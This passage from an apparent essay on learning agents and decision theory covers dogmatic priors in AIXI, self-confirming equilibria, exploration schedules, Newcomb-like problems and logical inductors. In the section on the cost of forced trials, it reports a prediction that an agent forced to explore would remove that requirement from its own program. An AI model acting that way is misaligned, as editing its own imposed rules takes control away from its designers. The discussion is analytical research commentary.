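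| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + c/12, up to a maximum of 1 | 3 | 6 |
| c/(12 − c), up to a maximum of 1 | 6 | 6 |
| c/12 | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. Under the middle belief, for instance, a selfish proposer who offers c keeps 12 − c with probability c/(12 − c), so the expected payoff is c dollars. This payoff rises with the offer until the offer reaches 6. Both goals lead to an offer of 6 under this belief, so the offer doesn't reveal the goal. Offers of 3 and 8 each identify a single type, but only because Manski allowed just six types.

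Manski's proposers differ in their goals rather than in how they evaluate untaken actions, but the obstacle is the same, and it can persist under repeated play. Suppose that responders actually behave as in the first row, and that a selfish proposer has the middle belief. The proposer offers 6 dollars and the responder always accepts, as the proposer expected. An offer of 3 dollars would be accepted three times in four and earn the proposer 6.75 dollars on average. The proposer thinks it would be accepted one time in three and earn 3 dollars on average, so they never try it.

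Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Any remaining differences in choice must then come from goals or rules. Manski calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people generally have even approximately rational expectations, because people trying to learn the probabilities face the same problems of inference as economists do. A wrong assumption about beliefs can also lead researchers to misjudge people's goals. In a model of decisions about education, Manski found that if students ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about the returns at all.

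*Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* describes a method for studying games of proposal and response without assuming rational expectations. The method cannot generally identify the share of each type of decision maker, but it does put informative bounds on those shares.

### A prior that makes almost any policy optimal

The beliefs in these examples were simple and chosen by hand. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a far more general result about AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a *prior*, a set of initial probabilities, that gives some weight to every environment in a very broad class, including all those a computer program could simulate. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it acts and observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer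 could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of perfect learning from experience.

The theorem concerns a *dogmatic prior*, under which the agent expects disaster if it departs from a particular policy. It makes the following assumptions:

- Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations.
- The agent discounts future rewards so that their total weight is finite. V(h), the value of a policy after a history h, is then a weighted average of future rewards and also lies between 0 and 1.
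- π is any policy that a computer could carry out, ξ is any prior of the broad kind that AIXI uses, and ε is any number above 0.

Leike and Hutter proved that there is another, equally broad prior ξ′ under which the next action π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected value under ξ is still above ε.

The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 for ever, which the paper calls going to hell. The new prior mixes the two:

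ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can favour one over the other. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and its probability for ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth more than ε, because both components agree about its value. Departing from π is worth nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most

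ε/(1 + ε) < ε

and the agent follows π.

With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident that any departure from its policy leads to hell. It will stick to any computable policy that it expects to yield more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. In a task that rewards correct guesses about a sequence of bits, it might follow a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own behaviour correctly.

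If the agent cares only about a fixed, finite number of steps, then for every policy there is a prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for such an agent, under which every policy is optimal. It scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way with equal probability, so each action seems to the agent equally likely to lead to any given result. An observer who knew that the agent had this prior and maximised expected reward could predict nothing about its behaviour.

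*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain a mixture such as ξ. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but becomes hell once the agent departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives the twins much more weight than the originals.

The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by a hell that comes later, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences when its horizon is that short. Another exception is a class of environments without permanent traps, where the agent can always get back to any situation, provided it looks further and further ahead over time. But agents can also get stuck without a deliberately perverse prior. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem (2016)*, when a single wrong action can mean a permanent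 loss, a Bayesian agent avoids actions that look dangerous and so may never explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior.

The theorem shows that, under a fixed decision rule, changing the prior can produce nearly any behaviour. An observer who knows that a learner is a perfect Bayesian maximiser of reward therefore still needs to know its prior to predict much of what it will do. The theorem doesn't directly address the dispute between CDT and EDT. As Hoang notes, rewards in AIXI's framework cannot depend on how likely the agent was to choose an action, so the framework cannot include a predictor that studies the agent's policy.

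### Errors that experience confirms

In a self-confirming equilibrium, players can hold false beliefs that nothing they observe will correct. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require each player's strategy to be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and require these beliefs to be correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, requires each strategy to be a best response to the other players' actual strategies, including how they would react to a move that nobody makes.

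*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example about patents. An international agency sets policy for two countries and wants to maximise total welfare. An investor has two units of capital to place. If a country grants foreign investors a monopoly, each unit invested there yields 1 for the country and 2 for the investor, a total of 3. Under competition, each unit yields 3 for the country and 1 for the investor, a total of 4. The agency's policy is to grant monopolies, but a tenth of the time one country's government refuses, and the investor puts both units in the other country.

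The agency's records show that countries without monopolies received no investment, so their welfare was 0, while countries with monopolies usually scored 3 and occasionally 6. Monopolies look like the better policy, so the agency keeps them. But if neither country granted a monopoly, the investor would still invest, because earning 1 on each unit is better than earning nothing. Welfare would then be 4 per country, compared with an average of a little over 3 for the countries that now grant monopolies. The agency never observes this because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

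The history would look the same if the investor really were determined to avoid countries without monopolies. The agency's belief would then be true, and the outcome would be a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer couldn't tell from the records whether the agency was right about the investor or held a false belief of the kind Fudenberg and Levine call superstitious.

A single decision maker can get stuck in the same way. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, but the player knows only that there are 90 balls in these three colours, and learns after each draw only whether the bet won. Betting on green wins about 39% of the time, which is more than a third, so the player may conclude that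 green is the most common colour and always bet on it, even though black would win half the time. A player who tries black early on might still have an unlucky run and never bet on it again.

The economist Michael Rothschild had proved a result of this kind in 1974. He considered a shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices, and treated its choice of price as a *bandit problem*, a choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Even if the shop experiments optimally, weighing what it could learn from each price against the profit it might lose, there is a positive probability that it will settle on the worse price and never find out.

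For example, suppose one machine is known to win half the time. A new machine wins either 70% or 30% of the time, and the player initially thinks these equally likely. Each win pays 1, and the player values a reward in the next round at 90% of the same reward now. The best strategy is to play the new machine until losses outnumber wins by two, then switch to the known machine for good. If the new machine is better, the chance that losses ever get two ahead is (3/7)², or about 18%. When the player switches, they still think there is a 16% chance that the new machine is better, but they expect to earn less by continuing to test it. A more patient player, who values the next round's reward at 99%, allows losses to get four ahead and abandons a better machine only about 3% of the time.

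This player has an ordinary prior, updates it correctly and explores as much as is worthwhile. Two such players with identical goals, rules and priors can still settle on different machines because one had worse luck in the first few rounds. An observer who arrived after they had settled might attribute the difference to taste or to different ways of reasoning. The player who gave up on the better machine didn't have a false belief in any strong sense, since the evidence supported a probability of 16%.

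### Can simplicity rule out the strange explanations?

One might argue that the observer should ignore far-fetched explanations, for two reasons. The first is that hardly anyone believes in imaginary fines or hells, so a sensible learner wouldn't either. The second is that the observer should prefer the simplest theory of the learner that fits the data, as scientists routinely do.

*Musings on Exploration* defends the version about learners. The hypothesis that a harmless-looking action is a trap needs an extra law of nature that applies only to that action, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives it less weight. Most real traps can also be detected from other evidence. For example, an agent can learn that firing a whole nuclear arsenal is dangerous by studying smaller explosions. A mistaken belief that an action is a trap can cause lasting trouble only if taking the action is the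 sole way to disprove it.

This argument does make some beliefs less plausible. A causal agent that has read the rules of the game, or has watched other players take both boxes without paying a fine, would need an odd prior to keep believing in the fine. In the patent example, Fudenberg and Levine point out that an agency confident of the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would invest without a monopoly. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine used this idea to develop a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict responses to untried moves. But these arguments require evidence from a source other than the untaken action, and a learner without such evidence has only its prior.

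It is also hard to say which priors are simple. The usual measure of a hypothesis's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, which depends on the programming language. For pure prediction the choice of language hardly matters, since changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter found no such guarantee for agents that act. They measured how strange the dogmatic prior is by the length of the programs that translate between its language and an ordinary one. With ε at 0.001, the translator from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one needs at most 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy π, but it is also short if π is simple. Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic language as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Defining natural languages as those with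 short translators would still require choosing a language to measure from.

Sensible beliefs don't prevent every error. The urn and slot machine examples involved no far-fetched hypotheses, and the players could still settle on the worse option. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* added that some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then fail, so the evidence before that moment doesn't reveal the problem.

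In the version about observers, the four agents in the first table are rival theories, and the observer looks for the simplest. The causal agent with the imaginary fine is less simple because the fine is an extra assumption. The greedy learner is simpler, since 0 is a common starting value for a stored estimate. But a program that always takes one box, with no beliefs and no decision theory, is simpler than any of the four. An observer who consistently chose the simplest explanation of the record would conclude that the learner isn't reasoning at all, and would expect it to keep taking one box even if the transparent box held a million.

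Suppose the observer weighs the explanations by Bayes' rule instead of just picking the simplest. For two explanations E₁ and E₂ and a record of choices D,

P(E₁ | D) / P(E₂ | D) = [P(E₁) / P(E₂)] × [P(D | E₁) / P(D | E₂)]

Observationally equivalent explanations give the record the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. An observer who starts out thinking the evidential agent is three times as likely as the greedy learner will still think so after a million rounds. A preference for simplicity can supply the initial odds, and these may be good if the observer knows how people usually build such machines, but watching the learner play doesn't change them.

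The odds between the explanations can change only if the learner does something that they predict differently. In the patent example, Fudenberg and Levine conclude that the players can leave their equilibrium only by experimenting enough with actions they don't normally take.

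## How much must a learner explore before its settled behaviour is informative?

The remedy for untested beliefs is *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn their results. In the simplest version, *epsilon-exploration*, the learner takes a random action in each round with a small fixed probability, epsilon (ε), and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If rewards depend only on the action, a learner that tries every action often enough ends up with accurate estimates. In a Newcomb-like problem, the reward also depends on how likely the learner was to take the action. Exploration changes that likelihood, so it can change the rewards as well as the learner's estimates of them.

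### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a company randomly chooses each day whether its cars drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the cars the same way every day, and careful driving may do much better than aggressive driving. But if the company then sells cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut in front of them, and journeys will take longer than the experiment suggested.

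The paper models such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*. In standard reinforcement learning, the probabilities of each reward and next situation depend only on the current situation and the learner's action. In a Newcomblike process, they also depend on the learner's policy π. The quantity q_π(a) is the true expected reward from taking action a while following π, including any later rewards that count. It is defined even for actions that π never takes. Most of the paper's results concern *continuous* environments, where a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly.

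Some policies undermine themselves, because an agent that follows them would do better to take some other action. A policy is *ratifiable* if this doesn't happen, and Bell and colleagues define two versions:

- A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it sometimes takes have the same q_π.
- A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, in addition, no other available action has a higher q_π.

A policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, because weak ratifiability compares only the actions a policy takes. In Newcomb's problem with the payoffs used earlier, a player who one-boxes with probability p has q_π = 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing.

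| Policy | q_π of one-boxing | q_π of two-boxing | Weakly ratifiable? | Strongly ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 15 | Yes | No |
| One-box half the time | 5 | 10 | No | No |
| Always two-box | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

### Where a learner can settle

A learner settles if its policy converges. Bell and colleagues prove two theorems about value-based learners that are *greedy in the limit*, meaning that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1. Both theorems also require the estimates to be accurate in the sense that they converge to q_π if the policy converges to π.

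Theorem 5 requires this accuracy only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often, and such a learner can settle only on a weakly ratifiable policy. Theorem 2 requires it for every action, in which case the learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In problems with several situations, both conclusions cover only those that the learner visits infinitely often. The results hold because, if some other action were better under the settled policy, accurate estimates would eventually reveal this and a greedy learner would switch.

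In a continuous environment, Q-learning and two common variants have the accuracy that Theorem 2 requires if they try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The learner must therefore never stop exploring, but it must explore less and less often to become greedy in the limit. Exploring with probability 1/n in round n satisfies both conditions.

A learner that explores Newcomb's problem in this way can settle only on two-boxing. If it stops exploring, only Theorem 5 applies, and any policy that always takes the same action can persist. The greedy learner described earlier, for example, takes one box for ever because it never tests its low estimate for two-boxing.

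The learner that kept exploring and the one that stopped may differ only in their exploration schedules. Neither program contains CDT or EDT, though an observer might conclude that the first learner follows CDT and the second follows EDT. The exploring learner has no model of the predictor, only estimates based on the rewards it has received.

However, endless exploration doesn't guarantee two-boxing, because the learner may not settle. Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and tries the other action in 1% of rounds. It usually one-boxes, and its estimates are 10 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. For simplicity, we ignore the rare rounds in which the forecast differs from the learner's usual action.

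1. Each exploratory two-boxing pays 15, because the predictor expected one-boxing. After eleven such trials, the estimate for two-boxing is 10.29.
2. This is above 10, so the learner makes two-boxing its usual action.
3. The predictor now expects two-boxing. The learner receives 5, and its estimate for two-boxing falls to 9.76.
4. The learner goes back to one-boxing until another exploratory trial pays 15 and lifts the estimate to 10.29 again.

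This learner never stops exploring, yet it one-boxes in about 98% of rounds. If its exploration gradually faded without ending, the share would approach 100%. This contradicts neither theorem, because the learner's policy keeps flipping and never converges. It is also consistent with Bell and colleagues' results about the frequencies of actions. An action's frequency can fall towards zero even if the action pays more than the usual one when the learner tries it as an exploration, provided that it pays less once the learner adopts it. A learner that started out two-boxing would continue to do so, because one-boxing pays nothing when the predictor expects two-boxing. The same program with the same exploration schedule can therefore one-box or two-box almost all the time, depending on its starting estimates.

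A learner's history can also determine which of several strongly ratifiable policies it settles on. In a coordination game, a player meets an opponent who follows the same policy. They each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. A learner that settles on b gets 1 per round and has good reason to stay, because when it experiments with a, its opponent nearly always plays b and it gets 0. Always choosing a is also strongly ratifiable and would give it twice as much.

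### Learners that never settle

In some problems, the learner has no single action to settle on. In *Death in Damascus*, a player must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the player will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. In the version Bell and colleagues use, Death predicts each city with the same probability that the player's policy assigns to it. If the player usually chooses Damascus, Aleppo is safer, and vice versa. Only a fair coin flip is strongly ratifiable, and it is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

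A learner that uses epsilon-exploration always has one favourite action, so its policy is never a fair coin flip. In Death in Damascus, if it also explores infinitely often, it can't settle on one city. It visits each city about half the time, but at any given moment it has a strong preference that Death can predict, so its average reward is close to 0. An observer who recorded only how often the learner visited each city could not tell it from a player who flips a coin, but an observer who also recorded its rewards could.

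A *softmax* learner can do better because its probabilities vary smoothly. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in a version of the problem where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The learners reliably approached the ratifiable policy, which goes to Aleppo two times in three, as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

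Slow cooling doesn't guarantee that a learner's behaviour settles. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem*, which has three actions and only one strongly ratifiable policy, an even mix of all three. Near that mix, each action's reward includes a bonus that grows with the learner's probability of taking it, so a learner that leans slightly towards an action gets more reward for it and leans further. Bell and colleagues prove that learners in a class that includes slowly cooling softmax learners almost surely never converge in this problem, provided they explore infinitely often and use the same learning rate for every action.

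Even the frequencies of a learner's actions may fail to converge. Bell and colleagues simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. With ε = 0.01, the share of past rounds in which the learner had played rock rose and fell in longer and longer cycles. They suspect that these frequencies never converge but have not proved it. An observer who arrived during a long run of rock could think that the learner had settled. Before interpreting behaviour that looks stable, an experimenter therefore needs a reason to think it will last, such as a proof about the learning rule.

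### When the environment contains another learner

A second learner can serve as the predictor. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) studied two sellers who repeatedly choose a high or a low price. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each seller earns more by choosing the low price whatever the other does, but both earn more if both choose the high price than if both choose the low one. Each seller uses a learning algorithm whose only information is that seller's own past prices and rewards.

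The results depend heavily on how the algorithms explore:

| How both sellers explore | Do they end up at the high price? |
|---|---|
| Random exploration that never fades, such as epsilon-exploration | Never, in the long run |
| Random exploration that fades away | Sometimes |
| Exploration by a fixed rule without randomness | Always, if the algorithms are identical |

Two identical pricing algorithms without randomness make the same choice in every round. Each learns only how much it earns when both charge the high price and when both charge the low one, so both settle on the high price, which earns more. Douglas and colleagues point out that sellers can therefore appear to collude without any communication or agreement. Two such learners could also pass for evidential agents that cooperate because each sees its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If both keep experimenting at random,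 however, each sometimes tries the low price while the other charges the high one, and learns that undercutting is more profitable.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports simulations in which cutting Q-learners' exploration rate from 10% to 0.001% made them cooperate less in this game over a range of payoffs. An earlier theory had predicted the opposite. An observer who knows only that a learner explores rarely therefore can't be sure whether this makes it cooperate more or less.

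Work on *performative reinforcement learning*, where deploying a policy changes the environment, bears on the same question. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, so in Newcomb's problem the stable policy is two-boxing. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that may never settle on one such policy. Mandal treats the policies the learner has used as a mixture, and asks whether a single alternative would have earned more in the environments those policies brought about.

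The *local* version of this test weights each possible improvement by how often the learner's own policies reach the situation where it applies. Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can learn to pass the local test in any environment, however abruptly the environment reacts to the policy. The *global* version weights each improvement by how often the alternative policy would reach the situation. Mandal gives an example in which every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount, although some policy passes the local one perfectly. A learner can therefore look stable simply because it seldom reaches the situations where it could do better.

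A policy can also be stable without being optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for pursuing such policies, and looks for an algorithm that converges to the policy with the highest reward in the environment that the policy itself produces. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues cite earlier results showing that learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores each policy by its worst expected reward over a set of possible models. With prizes of 10 and 1, it one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy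 exceeded 55%. But the agent already had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn from exploring.

### The chicken rule

An agent that can reason about a full description of the world may not need to try its actions at all. The chicken rule makes a proof-searching agent take any action that it provably won't take, and it works as an exploration step that never happens. Nesov, who came up with the rule, phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity" in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

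If the formal system proves only truths, the agent never acts on the rule, but having the rule in its program still blocks spurious proofs. An observer would see no trials and could not tell from the agent's choices that its program contained the rule.

Benson-Tilsen was unsure whether an agent able to rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only give those actions an infinitesimal probability. *Musings on Exploration* explains that estimates about very unlikely actions are unreliable because they involve dividing by a tiny number. For example, if an agent takes an action with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the joint probability of the action and an outcome becomes an error of 0.1 in the conditional probability.

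### Exploring in a market of bets

Agents that use logical inductors must actually try actions, because otherwise a wealthy trader can keep betting against the ten without ever losing money. With epsilon-exploration, the agent checks whether the market gives any action a probability below ε before it compares expected values, and takes that action if so.

If the market becomes too confident that the agent won't take the ten, the agent now takes it. Each time, the market settles the wealthy trader's bets and the trader loses money. Eventually better-informed traders set the price, and the agent takes the ten in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. With ε at 1%, the remaining exploration costs about 5 cents a round on average.

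A fixed ε means that the agent never stops making this sacrifice, so it would be better for exploration to become rarer over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, a post that credits its main idea to Garrabrant, examines how fast the rate can fall. Suppose the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n. The expected number of trials over all time is then

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

and a sufficiently rich trader can survive the losses. If the probability is 1/n instead, the corresponding sum grows without limit, though slowly: it is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. No trader can afford to keep betting against the better action in every round, and yet the share of rounds that the agent spends exploring falls to zero.

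But the trader need not bet in every round. Suppose it misprices the action only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores in the k-th of these rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected total number of trials is again 1. The agent can learn to act well in nearly every other round and still choose badly in all of these. This would matter to an experimenter if these rare rounds were the important ones.

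The post's solution is to explore infinitely often within every infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out. Each such set X has a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. In the k-th round belonging to X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, and the agent adds up the contributions from all the sets. The expected number of exploratory rounds within any one set is then infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite even when multiplied by a positive weight. The overall probability of exploring still falls to zero.

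Slow feedback complicates the proof that the trials happen. The proof would rely on a trader that could get rich by betting against exploration if it stopped, but a trader that waits a long time to learn whether the agent explored may run up unlimited debts in the meantime. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* raised this problem, and its author later added that it disappears if the feedback arrives within a predictable delay.

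### Testing every promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard of rationality that makes no reference to what untaken actions would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

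- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent gets this reason by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and adding up the rewards minus the promises. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this running total must fall without limit.

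The paper illustrates the standard with the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. Option a₀ gives a reward of ½. Option a₁ gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts, including its own choice, and always took the better option would contradict itself. If it chose a₀, a₁ would be worth 1, so it should have chosen a₁. If it chose a₁, it would get 0, so it should have chosen a₀.

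The claim that a₁ is worth 1 holds only when the agent doesn't take a₁, so it never affects any reward. When taken, a₀ pays ½ and a₁ pays 0. Consider the hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises ½. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's running total stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least ½ in all but finitely many rounds. By the no-overestimation requirement, the agent's average reward must be at least ½ in the long run, which is possible only if it chooses a₀ in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1 loses a point in every test.

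Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each receives a small allowance. In one suitable scheme, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/n in round n. If that hypothesis recommends a₁, it receives about 14.4 in total over the first million rounds. It must pay more than ½ each time it outbids the reliable hypothesis, and it gets nothing back, so although the tests of a₁ never stop, they become very rare, with fewer than thirty in those million rounds.

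Agents of this kind learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every choice, including the tests, because one-boxing then always pays the large prize. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows only the learner's probability of choosing each action, so it can't foresee a random trial. Both kinds of learner keep trying both actions forever, but they can favour different choices because their trials bring different rewards.

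The standard doesn't determine every choice, either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game against each other can converge to, or arbitrarily close to, any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself by sticking to a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation. Knowing that both agents meet the standard is therefore not enough to predict which pattern they will reach.

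### The cost of forced trials

Exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. *Musings on Exploration* argues that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe in a world with irreversible traps, such as flying downwards when close to the ground or overwriting one's own program with random data. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that would destroy everything of value for ever, but that thorough exploration requires trying it.

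Exploring more rarely doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose that every exploratory step takes the fatal action. An agent that explores 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. If it explores with probability 1/n from round 2 onwards, its chance of surviving to the end of round N is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/N) = 1/N

which also falls to zero. With the 2⁻ⁿ schedule it has a 29% chance of surviving for ever, but that schedule explores too little to defeat the wealthy trader. When the trials are independent, any schedule whose expected number of trials is infinite is certain to try the fatal action eventually.

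*Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and doesn't expect a trap. The post also predicts that an agent forced to explore would remove that requirement from its own program. One commenter objected that an agent would keep the requirement if it recognised how useful exploration was. Another suggested that an agent could learn mostly from the trials of similar but simpler agents, so that few agents would come to harm. The author replied that the standard designs would still have each agent explore infinitely often.

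Exploring only when it seems worthwhile is sensible for the learner but doesn't solve the observer's original problem. The player in the previous section who abandoned the better slot machine was exploring optimally, and an agent with a dogmatic prior sees no value in testing actions it expects to go badly. When such a learner stops trying an action, an observer can infer that further trials didn't seem worthwhile to the learner, but not that the action is bad.

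Aryal and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with two slot machines, one of which won 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine could also lose the player 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, Bayesian agents that assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a disaster in about 65% of runs. The rate was 4% for the worst-case agent, and also for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs that always took the option with the highest expected reward. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had no disasters because it avoided the better machine, even though that machine was nearly always harmless. As a result, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6 points, against 0.4 for the accurate Bayesian agent.

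*Musings on Exploration* favours another option, in which the agent hands the decision to a human adviser whenever it suspects a trap, learns from what the adviser does, and asks less often as it gains experience. This works only as well as the adviser understands the danger. A commenter doubted that any agent could be almost certain to avoid every trap, and thought it more realistic to aim for an agent that acts optimally according to its designers' beliefs. The agent should then take an action with a 70% chance of paradise and a 30% chance of ruin if the only alternative gives even odds, although the action may be a trap. Afterwards, neither the agent nor an observer can go back to find out what the alternative would have led to.

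## Does trying an action at random show what choosing it deliberately would bring?

Exploration shows a learner what happens when it takes an action at random. If nobody predicts the learner, the same thing would happen if it chose the action deliberately. But people and programs that do predict it respond to what it usually does. They may fail to predict a random trial, so its result may differ from that of a deliberate choice.

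Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard. The applicant, like everyone else in their world, occasionally acts at random. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's program, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they were sure of getting away with it. A random theft may go well for the applicant, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. But an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would look untrustworthy and wouldn't get the job. If the applicant judges stealing by the results of random thefts, it will look like a good idea.

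The applicant could keep separate records for random and deliberate thefts, but would then learn nothing about deliberate thefts from the random ones. Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration reliably corrects beliefs only if the agent can't tell beforehand whether it is about to explore. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that could tell might accept that taking the ten pays well when it explores and still believe that it pays nothing otherwise.

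### Paid for being expected to take the five

In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the agent gets 10 for taking the ten whether it does so at random or deliberately, so random trials correctly show what choosing the ten would bring. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the agent still gains by taking the ten, but gains far more if the market of bets that supplies its probabilities makes it likely that the agent will take the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same knowledge as the agent.

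For example, suppose the agent receives the sum it takes plus 100 dollars times the market's probability that it will take the five, and that it tries its less favoured action in 1% of rounds.

| Agent's usual action | Market's probability for the five | Total from taking the five | Total from taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | 1% | 6 | 11 |
| The five | 99% | 104 | 109 |

The market has no information about which rounds are trials, so its probability is the same whichever action the agent takes. The ten therefore pays 5 more in both rows, and Garrabrant concludes that the agent will converge to taking it almost always. The agent then earns about 11 a round. Habitually taking the five would earn about 104, but a single trial of it pays only 6, because one trial doesn't change the market's probability.

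Exploration can undermine cooperation in the same way. Garrabrant considers an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict its random defections and still cooperates when they occur, so they score well and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection and defects too, but the agent treats this change as unrelated to its own choices.

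A much more powerful predictor could work out when the agent would explore. Trying the five would then earn the large payment and trying the ten would forfeit it, so the agent would learn from the same exploration to take the five.

### One learner, two predictors

The two-boxing learner described earlier illustrates the effect. It starts with estimates of 4 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing and has a learning rate of 0.1. The payoffs are unchanged, but the learner now also tries its less favoured action in 1% of rounds.

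Suppose first that the predictor foresees every act, random trials included.

1. The learner begins by taking both boxes. It receives 5 each time, and its estimate for two-boxing falls to about 5.
2. Its first trial of one-boxing pays 10, because the predictor saw it coming. The estimate for one-boxing rises from 4 to 4.6.
3. The second trial also pays 10, and the estimate rises to 5.14.
4. One-boxing now looks better, so the learner makes it the usual action and receives 10 in nearly every round. Its occasional trials of two-boxing pay 5.

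On average this takes about two hundred rounds. If the predictor instead forecasts only the learner's usual action, the first trial of one-boxing pays 0. The estimate falls from 4 to 3.6, then to 3.24 after the next trial, and the learner keeps taking both boxes.

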